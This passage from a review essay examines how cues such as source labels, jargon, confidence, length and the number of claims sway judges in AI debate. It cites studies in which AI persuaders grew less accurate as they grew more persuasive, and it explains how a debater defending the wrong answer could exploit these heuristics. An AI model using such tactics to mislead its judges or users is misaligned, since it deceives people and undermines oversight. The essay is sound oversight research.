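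Human experts could still have an advantage of up to three points. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped people who hadn't believed the label, the estimate rose to 1.82 points and came close to significance (*p* = 0.063). Both labels described the author as an expert, so the experiment can't show what would happen if readers thought the author was incompetent. The messages also used evidence and logical arguments, which may have given readers enough information to judge them without considering the source.

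Other experiments have found larger effects, mostly on people's ratings of a message and its author:

- In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher overall when it had an expert label than when it had none (*d* = 0.47). Labels made little difference to advice in an expert's style.
- In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which asked people to look for fallacies in comments, readers gave higher trust and overall ratings under a human label than under an AI label.
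- *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they had an AI label than when the same arguments had a human label, especially if the human was supposedly an expert.

These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, because people can rate an author lower and still be persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues measured support for each policy before and after the message, which is closer to what matters for a verdict. A judge may say she trusts human experts more than AI and still decide as she would have without the label.

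Some labels also fail because readers don't believe them. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), 46 percent of the people who received AI feedback under a human teaching assistant's name disbelieved the attribution. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 89 percent of readers in the human-expert group accepted the label, which makes it harder to attribute the study's small effect to disbelief.

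When a text isn't labeled as human- or AI-written, readers' guesses about its author seem to have little effect on how credible they find it. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-generated health dialogues. Those who recognized that an AI had written them rated their credibility 4.11 on average, compared with 4.18 among those who thought two people were talking.

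### When both debaters are the same model

In many AI debates, both debaters are copies of one model, so their credentials are identical. However much the judge trusts the model, that trust should cancel out. Suppose the judge thinks that an assertion from this model triples the odds of the claim it supports. If one debater says a letter is genuine and the other says it is forged, the odds that it is genuine are multiplied by 3 and then divided by 3, which leaves them unchanged.

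Two debaters with the same underlying knowledge can still write differently. One may write like a document examiner and the other like an intelligent amateur, and a judge who infers expertise from style will wrongly think that the first knows more.

In two groups of Cooper and colleagues' experiment, the plaintiff's expert had credentials as good as the defense expert's. The plaintiff won 11 of 12 verdicts when this expert used complex language and 9 of 14 when the expert used simple language. That gap could be due to chance, but jurors put the probability that PCBs had caused the illness at 96 percent after the complex testimony and 53 percent after the simple testimony, a statistically significant difference. Sounding technical may give a speaker an advantage over an opponent who seems equally qualified.

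Cruz and Lombrozo's results suggest that technical language would remain a problem even if both debaters used it equally, because jargon helps a bad explanation more than a good one. In their experiment with follow-up questions, complete explanations initially scored about 1.4 points higher than circular ones when both were in plain language, but only about 0.7 points higher when both contained jargon. If the debater defending the wrong answer more often has a gap in its argument, technical language on both sides will tend to help that debater. These ratings were of single explanations, so Liu and colleagues' debates, in which one side used jargon, test its effect against an opponent more directly.

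Asking both debaters to write plainly should therefore make gaps in their arguments easier for a judge to see, though it would also remove some precision that a strong technical argument needs. A debater could keep a necessary term and explain what it adds to the argument. For example, if the handwriting expert says the ink is "iron gall", he should add that forgers can make this ink too.

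## Expressed confidence

A firm tone can suggest knowledge as effectively as technical vocabulary, and is even easier to adopt. In the dispute over the letter dated 1791, the side that relies on the handwriting says the letter is genuine beyond serious doubt. A judge who knows nothing about old paper may assume that nobody would say this without good grounds. She would be using the *confidence heuristic*, the rule that people who sound sure probably know what they are talking about.

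### When confidence is informative

Thomas and McFadyen, who first proposed the heuristic as a theory, were describing people who want the same outcome but have different information. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends would enjoy the Thai restaurant more, but they would rather eat at the other one than not eat together. Ava will probably sound surer than Ben, and he should go along with her even if she never explains why. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that such pairs reliably reach the best outcome if speakers sound as sure as their information warrants and listeners weigh what they say by how sure they sound.

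Confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. A used-car dealer may say confidently that a car will last at least five more years, and he may well know more than the customer, but he wants the sale whether or not the claim is true. A debater has a similar incentive because it wins when the judge picks its side. If debaters sound equally certain whether they are right or wrong, their certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge should ignore it.

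A speaker with something to gain may have convinced himself of what he says, so a judge who watches for signs of bluffing could still be misled. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) had people do a difficult mental task, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became more confident about their performance, even in private.

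Pulford and her colleagues tested partners with common interests. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a culprit among nine photos. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the culprit that the other couldn't see. On the main trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the photos, while the other's resembled none. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. They earned 40p each if both chose the culprit, 20p each if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

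Partners with good evidence were more confident afterwards than partners with poor evidence (70 versus 57 on a 100-point scale) and got their way more often (on 61 percent of trials versus 32 percent). People with a poor likeness chose the culprit 7 percent of the time when working alone in a pilot study, and 60 percent of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

In the second experiment, pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, a task with less to discuss, and the better-informed partner prevailed on 86 percent of trials. In the third, some pairs did this task face to face and others by instant message. The better-informed partner prevailed on 85 percent of trials overall, with no detectable difference between the two formats. People apparently don't need to hear a voice or see a face to work out who knows more, so the heuristic could also operate in a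 written debate.

The 86 percent is less impressive given that people with poor evidence chose the right shape about half the time when they worked alone. The researchers also varied the evidence, not the confidence itself, so something other than confidence may have persuaded the partners. In the third experiment, the better-informed partner suggested an answer first on 73 percent of trials. People who answered first more often also got their way more often, whether their evidence was good (*r* = 0.40) or poor (*r* = 0.43). Pairs who used instant messages seldom discussed how sure they were. Answering first may express confidence, or it may just give a partner with no strong view something to agree with. Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote simultaneously, which removes this cue.

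Among people with poor evidence, those with more dominant personalities prevailed more often. So even partners who want the same thing can mistake forcefulness for knowledge.

### Calibration and the appeal of overconfidence

A speaker is *calibrated* if his stated confidence matches how often he is right. Of all the claims he makes with 75 percent confidence, about 75 percent should be true. Suppose two financial advisers make the same predictions about whether each of 24 stocks will rise, and 18 of the predictions are right. The first adviser always says he is 75 percent sure, and the second always says 90 percent. The first is calibrated, while the second is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

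A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

Calibrated adviser: (18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 24 = 0.1875

Overconfident adviser: (18 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90²) / 24 = 0.21

The overconfident adviser does worse overall, but he comes closer to the outcome than the other adviser on 18 of the 24 stocks. A client who compares the two after each prediction will see that he does worse overall only if she keeps track of how badly he missed on the other six.

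Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave college students a similar choice between two fictional advisers. Both leaned the same way on each of 24 stocks and were right 18 times, but one expressed 15 points more confidence than the other. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. This preference alone doesn't show that they used the confidence heuristic, because the overconfident adviser's forecasts were closer to the outcome most of the time. The third experiment provides better evidence, since the advisers' confidence affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made.

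It isn't clear that a more thoughtful judge would do better. The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) suggests that people who enjoy thinking should rely less on a cue like confidence, but in Price and Stone's third experiment they seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly than others did. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found a result closer to the ELM's prediction. Reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain. Enjoying thinking and being reflective are not quite the same trait, which may explain the conflict. Palmeira and Heath's finding also suggests that confidence is most likely to backfire when the listener knows the question is uncertain.

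### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

A confident speaker loses more credibility from an error than an unsure one does. In the first experiment of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 48 students read a trial transcript about a campus break-in. The key witness was either certain of his testimony or admitted that he wasn't. In half the versions, he was also wrong about when the thief left the room. The students found the certain witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did.

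In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Both witnesses were equally sure about the accident, but one was less sure about what he had been doing earlier that day. Participants at first believed the fully confident witness more. He lost that advantage when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that participants then found the less confident witness more credible, but Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, describes the two as about equally credible.

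In 2008, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun ran a follow-up to test whether participants had simply come to prefer modesty. It included versions in which the less confident witness was wrong about the detail he had been sure of and right about the one he had doubted. Lebensfeld reports that people found him more credible than the fully confident witness when he had doubted the detail he got wrong, which supports the idea that they were judging his calibration.

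Judges have good reason to treat a confident error as serious. Suppose a speaker always says he is 95 percent sure, and a judge thinks it equally likely that he is right 95 percent of the time or half the time. After one error, the odds that he is as good as he says are 0.05 to 0.5, or 1 to 10. A speaker who says he is 60 percent sure should be wrong 40 percent of the time, so one error is much weaker evidence against him.

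People also consider whether a mistake was reasonable. In another experiment from 2008, a witness confidently misidentified a passenger who turned out to have an identical twin. Once participants learned about the twin, the witness regained the credibility he had lost. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, confirmed this and tested the reverse case, in which a confident speaker is right by luck. In their example, a witness names the correct passenger, but camera footage shows that he could not have seen the passenger's face. Speakers like this lost trust even though they were right, because listeners judged their confidence against their evidence as well as the outcome.

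*Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, treats confidence as a commitment by which the speaker stands to lose something if the message proves unreliable. This gives listeners a reason to believe the message. An anonymous AI debater that a judge meets only once has no reputation with her to lose. The threat of losing the debate has to give her that reason instead, and it can do so only if she discovers the error before she gives her verdict.

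### When checking is costly or impossible

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Participants estimated strangers' weights from photos of their heads and shoulders, then saw advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95 percent sure of a ten-pound range, and unconfident ones about 30 percent. Half the advisers in each group were right about five photos in a row, and half were wrong about all five. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of winning a $100 prize.

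The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved toward the advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

A value of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that she adopted it completely.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photos. They rated a confident adviser most credible if he was accurate (4.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.67 for an accurate, unconfident one) and least credible if he was inaccurate (2.23, compared with 2.84 for an inaccurate, unconfident one). Their estimates depended on whether the adviser had been right, and his confidence had no significant effect on them.

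In the second study, 377 people got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, got no feedback, or could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photo. The table shows how far they moved toward the advice.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Confidence had a significant effect when feedback was absent or costly, but not when it was free. Sah and colleagues tested the three conditions separately, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that feedback changed the effect. People without feedback also had good reason to follow the more confident adviser, because they had heard that he had better information and had no evidence that his confidence was misplaced.

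More worryingly, those who could buy feedback bought it for an average of 1.58 of the five photos when the adviser was unconfident, but only 0.63 when he was confident. Refusing to buy may have been sensible, because feedback cost a ticket, half the most they could earn on a photo, and arrived too late to help with that photo. But they should have been more interested in checking the confident adviser, because they relied on him more and would have learned more about him from a single error.

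The confident adviser was about twice as persuasive as the unconfident one among people who never bought feedback (0.83 versus 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who did (0.67 versus 0.68). People chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more skeptical from the start.

People also didn't seem to notice how much confidence affected them. When they could buy feedback, they rated confident and unconfident advisers as about equally credible but followed the confident ones more. A debate judge might give weight to a debater's tone and still honestly report that it hadn't impressed her.

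The inaccurate advisers were easy to catch if anyone checked, because they were wrong five times in a row. Milder overconfidence is much harder to catch. A speaker who claims 90 percent confidence but is right only 75 percent of the time still has a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of passing four independent checks. Sah and colleagues suggest that Price and Stone's overconfident adviser may have escaped punishment partly because he exaggerated only slightly. A debater that slightly overstates its case may therefore gain more than one that claims to be certain of everything.

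### Good arguments against confident wrong answers

Advisers in these experiments gave estimates without explaining them, so listeners had little to go on besides confidence and past accuracy. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) studied problems in which people could give reasons for their answers in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

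In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris each solved three problems of this kind. After each answer, they read an argument that another student had given for either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. The arguments were about the same length and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". When students who had answered wrongly read an argument for the correct answer, they switched to it 45 percent of the time. No student who had answered correctly switched to the wrong answer.

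People who give the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem are usually very sure of it, with average confidence above 80 percent in an earlier study. Yet in Trouche and colleagues' second experiment, which used a logic puzzle, the most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. The researchers then had adults and ten-year-olds discuss problems in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same kind alone, which they could hardly have done if they had only deferred to a confident speaker.

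Discussion seems to be essential. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

Confidence had a larger effect in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson, confidence influenced groups more than correctness did, partly because people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer tended to keep quiet if they weren't sure of it. A debate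 avoids this silence by giving both sides a turn to speak.

Trouche and colleagues think that some people in the multiple-choice studies had guessed the right answer and so had no good argument to offer. They therefore used problems that people could rarely get right without understanding them. They deliberately chose the case most favorable to argument, so their results show that people *can* follow reasons over confidence, but not how often they do.

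These problems also have answers that a listener can recognize as correct. Once somebody suggests 5 cents, anyone can check that a $1.05 bat and a 5-cent ball cost $1.10 together and differ by a dollar. In the complexity analogy for debate, such problems belong to NP, so a single honest adviser is enough. Debate is meant for harder questions, such as whether a chemical caused a man's cancer. In Pulford and colleagues' shapes task, at the other extreme, neither partner could say much to justify an answer, and the partner with better evidence prevailed more often than in the photo task. Between these extremes, the best a debater can do is find a part of the question that the judge can check, such as the watermark in the letter dispute.

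### What an opponent can expose

A debate judge usually has to give her verdict before she can learn the correct answer, much like the participants who received no feedback on their advisers. If she heard only one speaker, she would have to look for errors herself, and Sah and colleagues' results suggest that she would look less when the speaker sounded sure. An opponent has a reason to look for errors even when the speaker sounds sure, and can point her to the exact claim that fails, which makes checking much easier for her.

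The same tactic can hurt a debater who is right. The car accident witness lost credibility over what he had done earlier that day, which had little to do with who caused the accident. A debater with a bad case could search for a similar slip in an opponent's otherwise sound case.

An opponent can make a speaker's warranted confidence look unwarranted even when the speaker has made no error. Lebensfeld and Smalarz found in 2022 that when people learned a witness had seen a crime under poor conditions, such as bad light or a long distance, they lost more trust in highly confident witnesses than in moderately confident ones, and ended up believing both about equally. Some researchers argue that highly confident identifications from a properly run lineup are very likely to be accurate even when the witness had a poor view. If they are right, the participants were disregarding good evidence when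 they stopped giving more weight to high confidence.

The most useful challenge shows the judge that the evidence can't support the confidence, as the camera footage did for the lucky witness. In the letter dispute, the reply about competent forgers does this, and the judge can follow it without knowing anything about old documents. But if the opponent says that nobody used this ink in 1791 and the other side denies it, the judge can't check the claim and can only compare how sure they sound.

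## Length, number of arguments and fluent delivery

A judge who can't check either side's claims can still see which side has written more. This can be informative, because people who know a subject usually have more to say about it. But a side can lengthen its case in several ways, and they don't all deserve the same weight. The side defending the letter dated 1791 could describe the same handwriting, ink and spelling in more words, which gives the judge nothing new to consider. It could add another reason, such as a wax seal from the right period. Or it could support its existing reasons with more facts, such as the years in which people wrote a certain form of the letter "s".

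Longer messages often do several of these things at once, as the longer speeches in Liu and colleagues' debates did.

### More words for the same reasons

In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) varied the number of words but kept the reasons the same. They gave 120 students in Milwaukee an interview transcript in which a biology graduate student explained why he was not strongly in favor of preserving the environment. He always gave three arguments, in either long versions averaging about 160 words each or short ones about half that length. Pretest readers rated the two versions as similar in strength.

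The strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, for example to show that environmental rules increase unemployment. One of the weak arguments was that future generations won't be around to enjoy the environment, because a third world war will destroy most life on the planet.

A week or two earlier, the students had listed what they knew about preservation and what they had done about it. The researchers sorted the students into three groups by how many items they listed. The table shows opinions after reading, adjusted for earlier opinions, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the speaker. The average before reading was 2.18.

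| Items listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Moderate number | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| Many | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among the students who knew least, long messages were about 1.5 points more persuasive than short ones. Strong arguments were 0.8 points less persuasive than weak ones, though that difference could be chance. Among the students who knew most, length made a difference of only 0.1 points, while strong arguments were 1.1 points more persuasive than weak ones.

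The pattern fits the dual-process models, but the statistical support is thin, with only 8 to 14 students in each cell. The interaction between knowledge and argument strength narrowly missed significance (*p* < 0.07), and the interaction between knowledge and length was further from it (*p* < 0.17). A more focused test for a steady trend across the three groups was significant for strength (*F* = 5.63) but not for length (*F* = 2.85). So the experiment shows that length persuaded the least knowledgeable students (*F* = 6.73), but doesn't establish that it persuaded them more than it persuaded the others. Knowledge also correlated with involvement in a pretest (*r* = 0.51), so the most knowledgeable students may have read more carefully because they cared more.

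Even the students who knew least rated the strong arguments as more valid than the weak ones, at about 10.5 versus 6.4 on a 15-point scale, but the difference didn't affect their opinions. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students recognized strong arguments by superficial signs, such as statistics and reputable sources, and so had little confidence in their own assessment. A debate judge might similarly say that one side argued better and still give the verdict to the side that wrote more.

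Length also made the speaker seem more expert (*p* = 0.05), but apparently not to the least knowledgeable students, whose opinions it changed. They rated his expertise the same either way, while the most knowledgeable group rated it about 2.2 points higher when his message was longer. This difference may be due to chance, since the researchers found no significant interaction. Still, the ratings don't support the obvious explanation that uninformed readers took the longer message for the work of an expert.

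### More reasons

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for comprehensive exams that would affect them personally or be introduced too late to do so. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exams. One weak argument was that requiring the exams of graduate students but not undergraduates was analogous to racial discrimination.

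Uninvolved students agreed more when they read nine arguments than when they read three. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) reports that even nine weak arguments persuaded these students more than three strong ones did. Involved students became more favorable when they read additional strong arguments but less favorable when the additional arguments were weak, and they found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine weak ones.

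This design partly settles whether the involved students in Chaiken's first experiment were merely counting arguments. If involved students do that, nine weak arguments should have persuaded them more than three. Petty and Cacioppo also found that uninvolved students were more persuaded by more arguments, whereas in Chaiken's experiment the number of arguments had no significant effect on uninvolved students. Her students also learned whether the speaker liked undergraduates, which may have given them an easier cue to use.

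The number of arguments doesn't always affect persuasion. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes another comparison of three and nine arguments, this time of moderate quality. To raise involvement, the researchers let some students vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant effect. The paper's explanation is that the mention of a final exam made all the students diligent, which would have left no uninvolved readers, the group that the number of arguments should influence.

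A competent debater with a bad case will avoid arguments as silly as the one about racial discrimination, so it is more useful to know what happens when someone adds a reason that is relevant but not very strong. Weaver and colleagues studied this with real public information campaigns that listed ten reasons to do something. They compared each list with a version that kept only the best two or three.

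In one experiment, 34 smokers read either ten reasons to quit from a US government health agency or the two most serious ones. Those who read two were more inclined to quit, at 5.36 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.90 for those who read ten. In another, 107 students were more likely to say they would vote when given three reasons (6.25) than when given ten (5.54). People who design messages seem to expect the opposite. When the researchers asked a separate group to choose the better antismoking campaign, 88 percent picked the list of ten.

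Weaver and colleagues think that the writers of such lists add up the reasons while readers average them. In a third experiment, about exercise, the shorter list worked better on students who enjoy thinking (4.99 versus 3.66), while the others slightly preferred the longer one, though not significantly. This suggests averaging comes from careful reading. However, the samples were small, and most results only just reached significance.

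If careful readers do average, they are making a mistake. Suppose a watermark multiplies the odds that the letter is a forgery by 20, and a slightly unusual fold in the paper multiplies them by 1.5. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 30. A judge who averages the two factors, by taking the square root of their product, gets about 5.5. A side that correctly argues the letter is a forgery would then weaken its case by mentioning the fold, even though the fold supports it.

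Readers may have a better reason to mark down a padded list. Weaver and colleagues suggest that one specious argument could lead a reader to doubt everything else from the same source. They mention a few studies in which three strong arguments were sometimes more persuasive alone than together with three specious ones. This explanation works less well for arguments that are minor but sensible, such as quitting smoking to have better-smelling clothes.

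### Fluent delivery

A message can also be easier or harder to take in without any change to its reasons. Chaiken cites a 1976 study by Miller and colleagues in which people found fast speech more persuasive. One explanation is that listeners take fast speech as a cue that the speaker knows the subject. Another is that the speed leaves them less time to find fault.

On its own, a finding that fast speakers persuade more fits either of these explanations. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary speed and argument quality independently. If speed is a simple cue, it should increase agreement with both strong and weak arguments. If it interferes with thinking, it should work like the flashing lights in the distraction experiments, hurting strong arguments and helping weak ones. Weak arguments would benefit because listeners have no time to see the flaws.

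"Fluency" covers both rapid speech and plain writing, which have opposite effects on scrutiny. Rapid speech makes arguments harder to examine, whereas plain writing helps people evaluate them. Clear prose should therefore make a good argument more persuasive and a bad one less so, at least for a reader who is trying to evaluate the content. A reader who isn't may simply feel that smooth prose is right.

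Repetition also makes a message easier to take in, and experiments on it have included both strong and weak arguments. In 1989, Cacioppo and Petty played students a recorded appeal for comprehensive exams either once or three times in a row. Strong arguments made students only marginally more favorable than weak ones after one hearing, but clearly more favorable after three, so the extra hearings had helped them evaluate the content.

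In three later experiments on familiarity, repetition made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive when people did little thinking. When they thought harder, familiarity no longer helped the weak arguments. This suggests that repeating a bad point may not help a debater if the judge is paying attention.

It is unclear whether fluent delivery can make up for a poor explanation. Gittings and colleagues found no significant overall effect of hesitant delivery on verdicts, but they kept the evidence behind their expert's testimony the same throughout.

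In a written debate, the judge sets her own pace and can reread a sentence, which should remove most of the advantage of fast delivery. This helps her less when there is more text than she has time to examine.

### More facts

Current AI systems can produce relevant-sounding facts much faster than people can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults in text conversations. They randomly varied the strategy a model used, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Instructing models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

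The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The average correlation was 0.76, but its uncertainty range is very wide (0.05 to 0.99).

Models became less accurate when they gave more information. The table shows the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.84).

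| Persuading model | Told to provide information | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The same trade-off appeared between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The trade-off also appeared in open-weight models when a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive out of at least a dozen candidates. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2.

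With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. The most persuasive combination therefore produced roughly three times as many accurate claims as the average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also had no detectable advantage across all conditions once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy is probably a by-product of making many claims, because a model that has to keep producing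 facts may run out of well-supported ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37.

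Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. The number of claims was also more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, which suggests that padding alone would have been less persuasive. AI did not win by sounding more confident, since it used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also used fewer hedges.

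Limiting the AI changed its word count, speed and number of claims together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The total number of claims seems to have mattered more than their density. Multiplying average reply length by the average number of turns gives about 1,900 words for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one. By that estimate, the restricted AI made more claims per hundred words (about 3.4 versus 1.9) but persuaded less.

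Even the total number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a total of around 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice that many and was no more persuasive. Unless that was due to chance, something else in what the debaters wrote must have made up the difference.

### Whether a fact is an argument or a cue

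A reader who is persuaded by what a fact implies is responding to an argument, while one who thinks that anyone with this many facts must be right is responding to a cue. Hardly anyone could evaluate 37 claims properly in a short conversation, so most people probably do some of each. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between these possibilities. They add that a longer list might also persuade because it is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person.

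The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05) to people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This failure to notice errors doesn't show that they were only counting claims, because someone who thinks hard about an invented statistic but has no way to check it may also be persuaded by it.

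How long the effects lasted is slightly better evidence, because the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) predicts that attitudes based on cues fade faster. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, which would be unexpected if people had merely been impressed by the quantity. But the comparison is imprecise because so little of either effect remained.

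A better test would repeat Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 design with AI persuaders, varying the number of claims and their relevance separately. Adding irrelevant claims should increase persuasion if people respond to the number of claims, but should not help, and may well hurt, if people evaluate what the claims say.

A long list of facts often deserves less weight than it seems to, even when every fact is true and the judge considers each one. Suppose the side defending the letter names nine details that fit the period, and the judge decides that each multiplies the odds that the letter is genuine by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁹, or about 38, which raises her probability from 75 percent to 99 percent. But the nine details all bear on the single question of whether a forger would have been competent, since a competent forger would get all nine right and an incompetent one would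 get several wrong. If nine forgeries in ten are by competent forgers, the whole list should multiply the odds by only about 1/0.9, or 1.1, which raises her probability to 77 percent.

Counting facts may be a fair guide when two people argue from memory, but it is a much worse one when two AI systems can each produce dozens of relevant facts for whichever answer they have to defend.

### Correcting for length in ratings of AI

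The experiment with the restricted AI also shows how much length can affect ratings. When the AI wrote less, people rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. The shorter replies contained fewer claims, so some of the drop was a fair response to the content.

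AI developers have the same problem when they compare systems. They often show a person or an AI judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better, and longer answers tend to win. A system can then improve its score by writing more. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI model does the judging, adopted a statistical correction for this in 2024. In simplified form, such a correction assumes that

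log odds that answer A wins = *q* + *b* × *d*,

where *q* is the advantage of A's system apart from length, *d* is how much longer A is than B, and *b* is how strongly the judge favors length. Researchers estimate *q* and *b* from many comparisons, and then calculate how often the system would win if *d* were zero.

Suppose a system wins 65 percent of its comparisons, which is a log odds of 0.62, and its extra length accounts for 0.42 of this. The remaining 0.20 corresponds to a win rate of 55 percent, so most of its apparent lead came from length.

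This correction can also remove too much. If one system writes longer answers because it gives more good reasons, the formula may attribute some of the benefit of those reasons to length. Separating the two effects takes an experiment like that of Wood and colleagues, which keeps the reasons the same and changes only the words. The correction applies to an average over many comparisons, so it doesn't show whether a particular verdict was right.

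In a debate, a simpler remedy is to give both sides the same number of words, as Carro and colleagues did with turns of at most 100 words. This prevents a debater from winning by length alone, but it doesn't limit the number of claims. The restricted AI fitted nearly two claims into each reply of about 55 words, so at that rate a 100-word turn would contain three or four. A debater can make a claim in a few words, but refuting it properly may take 50, so an opponent with 100 words could answer only two.

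## What changes when an opponent can answer

In most persuasion experiments, people get one message with no reply. A debate judge also hears the opponent's reply, which could help her in several ways. The opponent can point out a flaw she would have missed, such as that a competent forger would also get the handwriting on the 1791 letter right. An opponent who sounds just as expert and just as sure cancels the first speaker's advantage in tone. Disagreement may also lower her confidence and so make her think harder, as the heuristic-systematic model (HSM) predicts.

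But the side with the wrong answer also gets to reply, and its objections may sound just as good. We can add this to the simple model of verdict accuracy. Let *q*₀ be the share of debates in which the wrong side has the more convincing reasons before anyone replies. Let *r* be the share of those debates in which the replies put the right side ahead, and *f* the share of the other debates in which the replies put the wrong side ahead. After the replies, the wrong side has the more convincing reasons in a share

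*q* = *q*₀(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*₀)*f*

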